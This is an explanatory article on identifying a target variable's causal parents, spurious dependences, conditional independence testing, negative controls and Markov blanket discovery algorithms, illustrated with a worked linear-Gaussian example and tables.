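# Recovering a variable's causal parents to test what a learned model relies on

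## What are causal parents, and why compare a model with them?

The causal parents of a variable are the variables that cause it directly, with no other variable under study in between. Statisticians, economists and epidemiologists look for them to predict what will happen when someone acts on a system. A machine learning model learns to predict a target variable from whatever inputs carry information about it, and those inputs may be causes of the target, effects of it, or variables that are merely correlated with it. Someone who knows the target's causal parents can compare them with the inputs the model relies on to find out how much of the model's accuracy depends on something other than causes.

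The usual accuracy test does not answer that question. Developers train a model on a random part of their data and score it on the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so a regularity in one is also in the other, whether or not it would hold in a different hospital, in a different year or with different equipment. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines "shortcuts" as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes pneumonia classifiers that depended on hospital identifiers, and models of sheet-metal quality that relied more on production speed than on the forces applied to the metal.

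In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in photoacoustic imaging, which uses laser pulses and ultrasound sensors to map how tissue absorbs light. They found that scanners of the same model leave different traces in their images, and that a network could still identify the scanner perfectly after the team had cleaned those images. They then trained one classifier for peripheral artery disease on data in which scanner and health status were correlated (a coefficient of −0.5), and another on data without the correlation. The first did well on test sets that kept or strengthened the correlation, but got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. Testing it on a random held-out sample of the correlated data would have shown only the good score, because the sample would have kept the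 correlation. The second classifier's performance was steady across all the test sets. When scanner and diagnosis were perfectly correlated in training, the classifier's predictions depended only on the scanner.

Different models can also have the same held-out score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same systems repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models scored equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, whose inputs are designed to expose a particular dependence. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

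### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The descendants of A are the variables reachable from A by following the arrows. In the standard case the graph is acyclic, meaning that following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

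A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, the equations have the form

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ and Uᵢ for noise, that is, everything that affects Xᵢ and is not among the variables under study. The sign ":=" marks an assignment. The left side takes its value from the right side, and one cannot turn the equation around as one could in algebra. Researchers commonly assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out a hidden common cause of two variables in the model.

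The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on the connection and the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and the state of the meat depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. An intervention sets a variable's value from outside and leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. For example, someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. The flame's equation then no longer applies, the arrows into the flame disappear from the graph, and the meat cooks as it would over any flame of that size. A person who sees an ordinary flame learns that the gas is on, but a person who lit the kerosene learns nothing about the gas. An intervention can also change a variable's equation without fixing its value, for instance by fitting a burner that gives less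 flame for the same gas.

Interventions define the arrows exactly. X is a parent of Y if intervening on X changes Y (or its distribution, where there is noise) while interventions hold all the other variables fixed at at least one set of values.

### Reading independences off a graph

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if X tells nothing more about Y once one knows Z: P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z). A causal graph implies a list of such independences, and the list links the graph to data. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) names three arrangements of three variables from which all larger graphs are built:

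- Chain, A → B → C. The two ends are dependent, and become independent given the middle. The grill's knob tells nothing more about the flame once one knows the gas level.
- Fork, A ← B → C. The ends are again dependent, and independent given the middle. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, plausibly because wealth drives both; among equally wealthy countries the link should vanish.
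- Collider, A → B ← C. Here the pattern reverses, and the ends are independent until one conditions on the middle. The gas level tells nothing about the igniter, but if the flame is out and the gas is on, nobody has pressed the igniter.

The rule for longer paths is called d-separation. A set Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z. Each variable is therefore independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The rule yields only independences that must hold. Others can arise by accident when two effects cancel, and the assumption that no such accidental independences occur is called faithfulness.

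### A worked example

Take a target Y and four other variables, with the graph X1 → Y → X2 ← X3 and X1 → X4. The equations are

Y := X1 + noise
X2 := Y + X3 + noise
X4 := X1 + noise

X1, X3 and the three noise terms are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Y has one parent, X1, and one child, X2. X3 is another parent of X2, and X4 shares a cause with Y.

Correlations do not reveal any of this. X1 and X2 have the same correlation with Y, about 0.71, though one causes Y and the other is an effect of Y. X4 has a correlation of 0.5 with Y but does not influence it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a similar example of two genes that correlate equally with a trait. Knocking out the gene that causes the trait reduces it, but knocking out the other has no effect because that gene only shares a cause with the trait.

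Now consider the best prediction of Y from the other four. X1 by itself predicts Y with an error equal to the noise in Y's equation, so the error variance is 1. The difference X2 − X3 equals Y plus the noise in X2's equation, which amounts to a second reading of Y, also with error variance 1. The two errors are independent and equally large, so the best use of both readings is their average:

(X1 + X2 − X3)/2, with error variance 0.5.

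X4 gets no weight because it is only a noisy copy of X1. X3 is independent of Y, but it gets a weight of −½ because X2 is a collider. Once X2 is in the predictor, X3 helps show how much of X2 came from Y. The three variables with nonzero weights form Y's Markov blanket, the smallest set for which, once its members are known, the other variables give no further information about Y.

A model trained on enough of these data will therefore put weight on an effect of the target, and it will be right to do so by the standard of its training. It has half the error variance of a model that uses the parent alone. Suppose, however, that the sign of Y's effect on X2 reverses, so that X2 := −Y + X3 + noise, while everything else stays the same. Write N for the noise in Y's equation and M for the noise in X2's. The old predictor now returns (X1 − Y + M)/2, and its error is

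Y − (X1 − Y + M)/2 = (2·X1 + 3·N − M)/2,

which has variance (4 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3.5. The error variance of X1 alone is still 1. The table adds the milder case in which Y stops affecting X2, and a predictor that ignores all inputs and always answers 0.

| Error variance of the predictor | Y raises X2 (as in training) | Y has no effect on X2 | Y lowers X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (X1 + X2 − X3)/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
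| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After the reversal, the formerly best predictor does worse than no predictor at all because it keeps its old weights. A model retrained in the new setting could still use X2 and would reach 0.5 again, with the signs of its weights on X2 and X3 switched. Even without a reversal, X1 alone predicts better than the old model if the effect of Y on X2 weakens from 1 to below about 0.38.

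The error of a predictor that uses only the parent X1 is the noise in Y's own equation. Interventions on the other variables cannot alter that noise, but a change in how X1 produces Y would damage this predictor too. Whether trained models restricted to causal parents gain as much on real data is an empirical question.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a smaller example of this kind, X1 → Y → X2. The noise in X1 and Y varies between environments, but the noise in X2 does not. When the noise variance is 10, least squares on both variables gives the effect, X2, a weight of 10/11 and the cause, X1, a weight of 1/11. When the variance is 20, the weights are 20/21 and 1/21. Only the regression on X1 alone has the same coefficient in both environments. If an intervention sets X2 to extreme values, such as a million, the error of any predictor that gives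 X2 weight can grow without limit.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this situation, in which the most accurate model must use the unstable variable, from one in which models that use it and models that don't can be equally accurate. The example would be of the second kind if X4 had no noise and copied X1 exactly. A model could then divide the weight between X1 and X4 in any proportion without changing its score. The details of training would determine the proportion, which would matter only if X4 later stopped matching X1.

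### The world's graph and the model's graph

A trained model is also a causal system. The graph for the predictor Ŷ = (X1 + X2 − X3)/2 has arrows to the model's output, Ŷ, from X1, X2 and X3, but not from X4. X2 is a cause of the model's prediction even though it is an effect of the target in the world.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs given to the algorithm. The two usually have the same values, but anyone who can run the model can enter a value that differs from the true one. The inputs cause the output regardless of the causal relations among the features in the world, and one needs no other causal knowledge to work out the effect of setting an input. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) applies this idea to neural networks, treating the network as a structural causal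 model and computing the average causal effect of each input on the output.

This makes reliance directly measurable. A model relies on an input if changing that input, with the others held fixed, changes its output. That is the definition of a parent, applied to the model's own graph. In the example, raising the input X2 by 1 raises the output by 0.5, while changing X4 has no effect, even though X4 is correlated with the output. Passive observation would make the difference harder to see. Janzing and colleagues describe a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, run on data in which the two are always equal. A method that averages over the values that usually accompany the second input wrongly attributes influence to that input.

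We can't experiment as freely on the world, since nobody can assign a disease to a patient to see what changes. But we need knowledge of the world to interpret what we measure on the model. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited driving planners, models that output a car's path, by removing one object at a time from the planner's input and measuring how far the path moved. In a controlled test, a planner depended about as much on a roadside object outside the car's corridor as on the vehicle ahead. The sizes of the two shifts could not show which dependence was legitimate, so Guo and colleagues used physics to check whether each object could get in the car's way. Without such knowledge, we have to find the parents through causal discovery, which recovers all or part of a causal graph from data.

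*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) warns that an accurate model's structure has, a priori, nothing to do with the structure of the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) supports this warning with two hypothetical models that track a phenomenon equally perfectly, one through a structure that matches the phenomenon's and one through a different structure. A faithful explanation of the second model gives a scientist a false belief about the phenomenon, and she cannot tell from the model's accuracy or the explanation's faithfulness which of the two models she has. In a practical example from *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), an ordinary model gave substantial importance to a personnel variable that had no causal link to the target, while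 a model built along the known causal graph relied on the two actual causes.

### Relative to which variables, and for what purpose

Whether a variable is a parent depends on which other variables are in the study. In the grill, the knob affects the flame only through the gas level. If the study leaves out the gas level, the knob becomes a parent of the flame. If nobody had measured X1, a common cause of X4 and Y in the example, Y would have no parent among the remaining variables, but X4 would still predict it. Whether a model relies on a non-parent therefore also depends on which variables were measured.

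Such reliance is not always a fault. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that machine learning often predicts a cause from its effects. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits infers which digit the writer intended from the image that intention produced, and the image is the only evidence it has. They also cite the correlation between storks and human births. A forecaster can use the number of storks to predict the birth rate as long as circumstances stay the same, but a government could not raise the birth rate by breeding storks.

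The artery classifiers of Bender and colleagues fall between these cases. The disease alters the tissue and the tissue alters the image, so a sound diagnosis from the image also relies on effects. A rule against using any non-parent would forbid this diagnosis as well as the use of the scanner's noise. The two differ because the disease should alter the tissue in much the same way at the next hospital, whereas the link between scanner and diagnosis came from which patients happened to be examined on which machine.

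## How is a spurious dependence detected?

A dependence between a variable and the target is spurious if it does not come from the variable causing the target. It can have four sources: a common cause of the two, an effect of the target on the variable, the selection of records into the dataset, and chance. A correlation coefficient does not show which source produced the dependence, so an investigator needs further evidence.

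In the worked example, X4 and Y correlate only because X1 causes both. Conditioning on X1 reveals this because the correlation then disappears. The check only works if the common cause has been measured.

X2 correlates with Y because Y causes it. An intervention can reveal this, but conditioning cannot, because no set of other variables makes a cause and its direct effect independent. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) note in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* that a variable becomes independent of its parents once someone intervenes on it. Randomizing X2 therefore removes its correlation with Y, while randomizing X1 does not remove X1's. Randomizing X4 would also expose the common cause, even if nobody had measured it.

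Selection creates a dependence when two variables both affect which records are included in the data. In the worked example, X3 and Y are independent, but both raise X2. Suppose a dataset contains only records in which X2 is above average. A record with a low Y is then usually included only if its X3 is high, so X3 and Y correlate at about −0.30 within the dataset. They show no correlation in data collected without the filter. Uneven sampling can also mislead. Sreekumar and Boddeti cite SARS-CoV-2 datasets in which most samples come from the United States and the United Kingdom, which could give a false picture of how the virus spread.

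Chance matters most in small samples and in searches over many variables. In 100 records, two independent variables show a correlation beyond ±0.2 about one time in twenty, so someone who screens 100 irrelevant variables should expect about five to pass that threshold. On fresh data, only about one in twenty of these false findings would pass again. Replication with new records from the same place does not expose the other three sources, because the common causes, effects and filter are still present.

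### A film title and the word "not"

A variable's dependence on the target can also be partly causal and partly spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare two words in film reviews, where the target is whether the review is positive or negative. The title "Titanic" may correlate with positive labels because of how someone collected the data, for instance if a search engine returns mostly positive reviews of famous films. Replacing the title with another doesn't change the sentiment. The word "not" also correlates with the label, but it does change the sentiment, since "good" and "not good" are opposites. It doesn't determine the sentiment alone, since "not bad" is mild praise.

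Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to texts that have both the word and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if another word that fits the context took the word's place.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that have neither. It is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label.

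The title has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, while "not" has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. These probabilities are averages over contexts, so there are exceptions. For example, if a reviewer praises a film by comparing it to "Titanic", replacing "Titanic" with another title could change the verdict.

Swapping titles is enough to show that the title is irrelevant, but swapping out "not" correctly changes the label, which shows only that the word matters. Testing whether a model treats "not" as decisive requires texts that all contain the word but have different labels.

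Joshi and colleagues also point out that both kinds of dependence can occur together. In datasets for natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, negation does affect the right answer. But the crowdworkers who wrote the examples tended to write contradictions by negating the first sentence, which strengthened the correlation between negation and the contradiction label. A test that finds a dependence between negation and the label cannot separate these two sources.

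### Testing conditional independence

If a common cause Z is continuous, hardly any two records share the same value of Z, so an analyst cannot simply compare records that match. A conditional independence test instead estimates how much dependence between X and Y remains after accounting for Z. The null hypothesis is that X and Y are independent given Z. The analyst computes a statistic that measures the remaining dependence, then works out how often a value at least that large would occur by chance if the null hypothesis were true. If it would occur in fewer than, say, 5% of samples, she rejects independence. This threshold is the intended rate of false rejections, also called type I errors. The test's power is the rate at which it rejects independence when X and Y are dependent given Z.

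The simplest such statistic is the partial correlation. It is the correlation between what remains of X and of Y after subtracting from each its best linear prediction from Z. For a single conditioning variable it is

r(XY·Z) = (r(XY) − r(XZ)·r(YZ)) / √((1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)).

Fisher's transformation turns this number into one with a nearly normal distribution:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

With n records and k conditioning variables, the analyst multiplies the absolute value of z by √(n − k − 3) and rejects independence at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.96. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes this as the fastest test in common use and the default for continuous data in most software that searches for causal graphs by testing independences.

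Take X4 and Y from the worked example, and suppose that a sample of 100 records gives correlations of 0.52 between X4 and Y, 0.69 between X4 and X1, and 0.70 between Y and X1. Without conditioning, z is 0.576 and the statistic is 0.576 × √97 = 5.7, far above 1.96. Given X1, the partial correlation is

(0.52 − 0.69 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.69²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0.037/0.517 = 0.07,

and the statistic is 0.07 × √96 = 0.7. Independent variables would produce a value at least this large in nearly half of all samples, so the analyst does not reject independence. For X2 and Y given X1, the true partial correlation is 0.58, which would give a statistic of about 6.5. The test correctly finds a dependence there, but the result does not show that Y is the cause.

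Averin and colleagues stress that a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence only under restrictive conditions, such as when the variables are jointly Gaussian. For example, if Y is X² plus noise and X is symmetric around zero, the correlation between X and Y is zero even though X largely determines Y.

### Tests for nonlinear data

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) replaces the linear predictions with any regression method the analyst trusts, such as a random forest. The analyst predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then multiplies the two prediction errors (residuals) for each record. The test statistic is the average product divided by its standard error. If X and Y are independent given Z, the statistic approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of records n grows, provided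 the regressions are accurate enough. This mainly requires the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n.

This test uses only the covariance of the residuals, because a test for any dependence between them can wrongly reject conditional independence. Shah and Peters give the example X = Z·A and Y = Z·B, where A, B and Z are independent noise. X and Y are independent given Z, but both tend to be far from zero when Z is, so their residuals are dependent even though they are uncorrelated.

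The covariance test misses dependences that cancel on average. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the residuals correlate positively at some values of Z and negatively at others, with an average of zero. The covariance test cannot detect this dependence, however many records there are.

Kernel tests can detect a dependence between X and Y that is positive at some values of Z and negative at others. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. For each pair of records, the test multiplies the similarities of their Z values, their X residuals and their Y residuals, where a residual is the part of a variable that a regression on Z leaves unexplained. It then averages these products over all pairs. The average is large if records with similar Z values and similar X residuals also have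 similar Y residuals. The analyst has to choose how close two Z values must be to count as similar. If the range is too wide, positive and negative dependences cancel, and if it is too narrow, too few pairs remain. According to He and colleagues, choosing the range that maximizes the test's power helps, but raises the rate of false rejections when the regressions are poor. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of records, so ten times as many records take a thousand times as long.

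Permutation tests shuffle the data instead of using a formula for the null distribution. To test whether X and Y are independent, an analyst shuffles the X values among the records many times and checks whether the real data show more dependence than the shuffled data. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) explain in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* why this fails for conditional independence. Shuffling also destroys the link between X and Z, so the shuffled data show less dependence between X and Y than the real data, even if Z accounts for all of that dependence. If Z takes a few distinct values, the analyst can shuffle within each group of equal Z. If Z is continuous, the analyst can sort it into bins, but Z still varies within a bin and may leave X and Y dependent there.

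An alternative is to draw a new X value for each record from the distribution of X given Z, and to repeat this to make M artificial datasets. If m of them have a statistic at least as large as the real data's, the p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + M). With 99 datasets, of which two match or exceed the real data, p is 0.03. Berrett and colleagues instead reorder the existing X values, giving more weight to orders that fit the distribution of X given Z. Both methods require that distribution, which is sometimes easier to learn than anything about Y. In genetics, for example, there are many sequenced genomes but far fewer with a known disease status.

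### Why no test works for all data

All of these tests make an assumption about how X or Y depends on Z, and Shah and Peters proved that such an assumption is necessary. Suppose that Z is continuous and that a test rejects independence in at most 5% of samples for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. Then it also rejects in at most 5% of samples for every distribution in which they are dependent given Z, so it detects dependence no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

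The proof starts with any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, and a test that rejects in more than 5% of samples. The next step is to round X and append its digits to Z, so far behind the decimal point that Z hardly changes. The exact value of the new Z determines the rounded X, which therefore adds no information about Y, so conditional independence holds. A little extra noise keeps the distribution continuous. The data are almost the same as before, so the test still rejects in more than 5% of samples, but these rejections are now false.

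The theorem does not apply if Z takes only a few values, because an analyst can then test ordinary independence within each group. If Z is continuous, she needs knowledge of the subject to choose a test whose assumptions fit, and the reliability of her p-value depends on that judgement. She may have reason to think that the relationships are linear or smooth enough for a particular regression method to learn, or that she knows the distribution of X given Z.

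He and colleagues argue that these tests often falsely reject independence in practice because of ordinary regression error, not because one variable is encoded in the thirtieth decimal place of another, which seldom happens in nature. If both regressions miss part of the effect of Z, the missed parts remain in both residuals and make them correlate. In two simulated setups, the kernel test falsely rejected independence in 21% and 10% of runs. More test data makes this worse if the regressions do not improve as well, because the test becomes more likely to detect the leftover correlation.

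Tests that update their result as records arrive face the same limit. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) shows that such a test can control false rejections over a limited period if its estimates are accurate enough. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that earlier worst-case bounds appear to overstate the problem considerably, and that a good predictive model of Y can reduce it further.

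### Non-rejections and repeated tests

Failing to reject independence does not show that two variables are independent. In the numerical case above, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation of X4 and Y runs from about −0.13 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with zero but also with a modest dependence. If the true partial correlation were 0.1, a test on 100 records with one conditioning variable would detect it only about 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 800 records.

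Power falls further as the conditioning set grows, from 17% with one conditioning variable to about 11% with 50. The loss is worse for categorical data, where ten yes-or-no variables divide the records into 1,024 groups, many of them empty or nearly empty. The interval is therefore more informative than the test result, because it shows how strong a dependence is still consistent with the data.

The chance of a false rejection grows with the number of tests. If an analyst tests 20 variables at the 5% level and all are independent of the target, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent of each other. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%, but the analyst then misses more real dependences. With 100 records and one conditioning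 variable, the chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 falls from 86% to about 50%. A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false.

A search for a causal graph involves many more tests. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, and each pair has 262,144 possible conditioning sets. Search methods run only a small fraction of these tests, but each result determines which tests come next. According to Averin and colleagues, a false rejection keeps a connection that does not exist, while a missed dependence deletes a real one and can also make the method draw other arrows the wrong way. So controlling the false discovery rate of the individual tests does not guarantee a correct graph. Missed dependences are a particular concern when looking for causal parents, since a single one is enough to remove a true parent.

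### Two traps in conditioning

Conditioning on every available variable can mislead, because conditioning on a collider creates a dependence. Given X2, for example, the partial correlation of X3 and Y is −0.58. This is the selection effect again, but here it comes from the analysis rather than from how the data were collected. The test is right to reject independence, but concluding that X3 causes Y would be a mistake. Avoiding that mistake requires either some idea of which variables are effects or a comparison of results across different conditioning sets.

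Conditioning on a common cause can also fail to remove a spurious dependence if the cause is poorly measured. Suppose the dataset contains only a reading of X1, with an error of variance s. The partial correlation of X4 and Y given this reading is s/(1 + 2s). If the error varies as much as X1 does (s = 1), the partial correlation is a third, compared with 0.5 without conditioning, and a test on 100 records would usually detect it. Even if the error variance is only a tenth of X1's, the partial correlation is 0.08, which a test on 1,000 records would detect about three times in four. Collecting more records only makes the false conclusion more certain. Sorting a perfectly measured X1 into a few coarse bins causes the same kind of problem.

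### Negative controls

No test can condition on an unmeasured common cause, but some graph discovery methods allow for hidden variables. Epidemiologists often use a simpler check, the negative control, in which they look for an association where they already know there is no causal effect. Finding one is evidence of bias. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) distinguishes negative control outcomes, which the suspected cause cannot affect, from negative control exposures, which cannot affect the target.

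Their main example is a study of influenza vaccination in the elderly. After adjustment for measured differences, vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk of hospitalization for influenza after the influenza season and a 17% lower risk of hospitalization for injuries. An influenza vaccine does not prevent injuries, so the researchers concluded that the groups still differed in some way the adjustment had missed, probably in how much people looked after their health.

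Another control is to look for an effect at a time when none is possible. An influenza vaccine, for example, can have no effect before the virus circulates. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* reports that, in Manitoba records, people who were later vaccinated already had lower rates of hospitalization and death before the season began. Adjusting for measured differences with standard statistical methods made this bias worse. The systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* found that nearly half of the studies still showed significant vaccine "effects" outside the influenza season after adjustment.

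The same pattern appeared with COVID-19 vaccines. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* examined deaths among elderly people after excluding those hospitalized with COVID-19. The vaccinated died at 0.45 times the rate of the unvaccinated, even after adjustment for age, sex, country of birth, other illnesses and weakened immunity. The ratio was 0.36 in the first 90 days and 0.56 afterwards, as one would expect if people close to death rarely got vaccinated.

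Negative control exposures work the same way. To study whether smoking during pregnancy harms the child, researchers compare the association for the mother's smoking with the association for the father's. The parents share many circumstances, but the father's smoking should have little direct effect in the womb. If both associations are equally strong, the shared circumstances are the more likely explanation. Studies of air pollution use future pollution levels as the control, because these cannot affect present health.

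A useful control must also be subject to the same bias as the relationship under study. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, point out that no test can verify this condition, so researchers have to argue for it. In a review that Bots and colleagues cite, only 4.3% of 184 papers with negative controls explained why the control should share the bias.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that a negative control can mislead whether or not it shows an association. An association may come from measurement error or conditioning on a collider rather than from an unmeasured common cause. An association may be absent because two biases cancelled or because the sample was too small. The size of the association also cannot be subtracted from the main result as a correction, because a common cause can affect the control weakly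 and the target strongly.

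## Which variables does the best predictor need, and how are they found?

Conditional independence tests can also identify variables a predictor does not need, which are those outside the target's Markov blanket. The blanket is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all others uninformative about the target. Many authors call this set the Markov boundary and use "blanket" for any sufficient set.

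As Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010), in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection*, explain, Y has exactly one Markov blanket if the distribution is faithful to a causal graph. It consists of Y's parents, Y's children and the children's other parents, which researchers call spouses. The rules for blocking paths show why:

- No variable lies between Y and a parent or child, so no conditioning set can block the arrow between them. Parents and children must therefore be in the blanket.
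- A child is a collider on the path from Y to the child's other parent. Because the child is in the blanket, this path is open, and the spouse must be in the blanket too.
- Any path from Y to a variable outside the blanket starts at a parent or a child. A parent has an arrow out of it towards Y, so it is not a collider on the path, and conditioning on it blocks the path. A child blocks the path if the next arrow leads out of it. If the next arrow leads into the child, it comes from a spouse, and conditioning on the spouse blocks the path.

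Only the first two steps need faithfulness, because they rely on an open path implying a dependence in the data. Without faithfulness, the parents, children and spouses are still enough for the best prediction, but a smaller set may also be enough.

In the worked example, Y's Markov blanket is X1, X2 and X3. X3 is independent of Y, but it is in the blanket because it is the other parent of Y's child X2. Adding X3 to X1 and X2 lowers the best predictor's error variance from 0.67 to 0.5. The blanket excludes X4, which is correlated with Y but is not its parent, child or spouse.

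Aliferis and colleagues give a more extreme example of a spouse's value. Two variables are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and a third is their sum, capped at 1. Neither number alone gives any information about the other, but whenever the sum is below 1, the sum and one number together determine the other exactly.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) proves that any set of variables that allows the lowest possible squared error must contain the whole blanket. The proof requires, among other conditions, that each member of the blanket affect the mean of Y, because a variable that changes only Y's spread belongs to the blanket but does not help predict the mean. It also assumes that the data come from the same distribution in training and in use. That assumption failed when Y's effect on X2 reversed, and the error variance of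 the predictor that used exactly the blanket rose from 0.5 to 3.5.

### What the blanket says about causes

The blanket contains all the causal parents but does not show which of its members they are. In the example, a search for the blanket returns X1, X2 and X3 as one unlabelled set. Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003) point out in *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* that this is still useful to an experimenter, because it greatly reduces the number of variables she has to consider as direct causes.

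If the target has no effects among the measured variables, it has no children or spouses, so every member of its Markov blanket is a parent. Survival cannot influence measurements taken earlier, so *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* interprets the members of survival's blanket as candidate direct causes. This argument also requires that the variables in the study have no unmeasured common causes.

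Hidden common causes can bring further variables into the blanket. According to *A greedy feature selection algorithm for Big Data of high dimensionality*, the blanket then contains every variable connected to Y directly or by a path of colliders. Suppose one hidden variable affects both Y and A, and another affects both A and B. Y's blanket then contains A and B, although neither is a cause or an effect of Y.

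### Adding variables, then pruning

Margaritis and Thrun, in *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods*, find the blanket with the grow-shrink algorithm, which starts with an empty set. In the growing phase, it adds any variable that is dependent on Y given the current set, until no such variable remains. In the shrinking phase, it removes any variable that is independent of Y given the rest of the set.

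The table shows a run on the worked example, with enough data for every test to give the right answer. The algorithm considers the variables in the unfavourable order X3, X4, X1, X2.

| Phase | Variable tested | Given | Partial correlation with Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | X3 | nothing | 0 | not added |
| Grow | X4 | nothing | 0.50 | added |
| Grow | X1 | X4 | 0.58 | added |
| Grow | X2 | X4, X1 | 0.58 | added |
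| Grow | X3 | X4, X1, X2 | −0.50 | added |
| Shrink | X4 | X1, X2, X3 | 0 | removed |
| Shrink | X1 | X2, X3 | 0.50 | kept |
| Shrink | X2 | X1, X3 | 0.71 | kept |
| Shrink | X3 | X1, X2 | −0.50 | kept |

X3 fails the first test and is added only after X2 is in the set, so the algorithm has to retest variables it rejected earlier. The algorithm adds X4 because X4 is correlated with Y and their common cause, X1, is not yet in the set. The shrinking phase later removes X4.

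In practice, grow-shrink first sorts the variables by the strength of their association with Y. Tsamardinos and Aliferis object that this order puts spouses near the end, since their association with Y is usually weak until the set includes a common child. Other variables may enter unnecessarily before the spouses do, and each one makes later tests less reliable.

Their own algorithm, IAMB (incremental association Markov blanket), instead recalculates every association after each addition, then adds the variable with the strongest one. In the example, X3 starts with a correlation of zero. If X2 enters first, X3's partial correlation becomes −0.58, as strong as X1's and stronger than X4's 0.38.

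Tsamardinos and Aliferis compared the two algorithms on simulated networks of 50 to 1,000 variables. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 100% for perfect separation of members from non-members and 50% for guessing. When the blanket had one spouse among six members, IAMB scored 92% on average and grow-shrink 87%. With four spouses among seven members, the scores were 87% and 74%. They caution that IAMB's repeated choices need more data, so grow-shrink's fixed order may work better in small samples.

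### Finding the neighbours first

Both algorithms have to condition on the whole blanket at some point, which takes a lot of data if the blanket is large. *HITON* (2003) introduced a search that avoids this by looking first for Y's neighbours, meaning its parents and children, and only then for the spouses. In the version that Aliferis and colleagues describe, the search has three steps:

1. Sort the variables by their association with Y and discard those with none. Add the others one at a time to a list of candidates, and remove any candidate that is independent of Y given some subset of the other candidates.
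2. Run the same search from each remaining candidate, and keep the candidate only if Y appears among its neighbours.
3. Consider the neighbours of Y's neighbours as possible spouses. Take a set that makes such a variable independent of Y, and add the neighbour that connects the two. If they become dependent, the variable is a spouse.

In the example, the first step removes X3, which has no correlation with Y, and X4, which is independent of Y given X1. X1 and X2 remain and pass the second step. The possible spouses are X4, a neighbour of X1, and X3, a neighbour of X2. X4 is still independent of Y given X1, so it is not a spouse. X3 is unconditionally independent of Y but dependent on Y given X2, so it joins the blanket. This result also shows that X2 is a child of Y, but X1 could still be a parent or a child.

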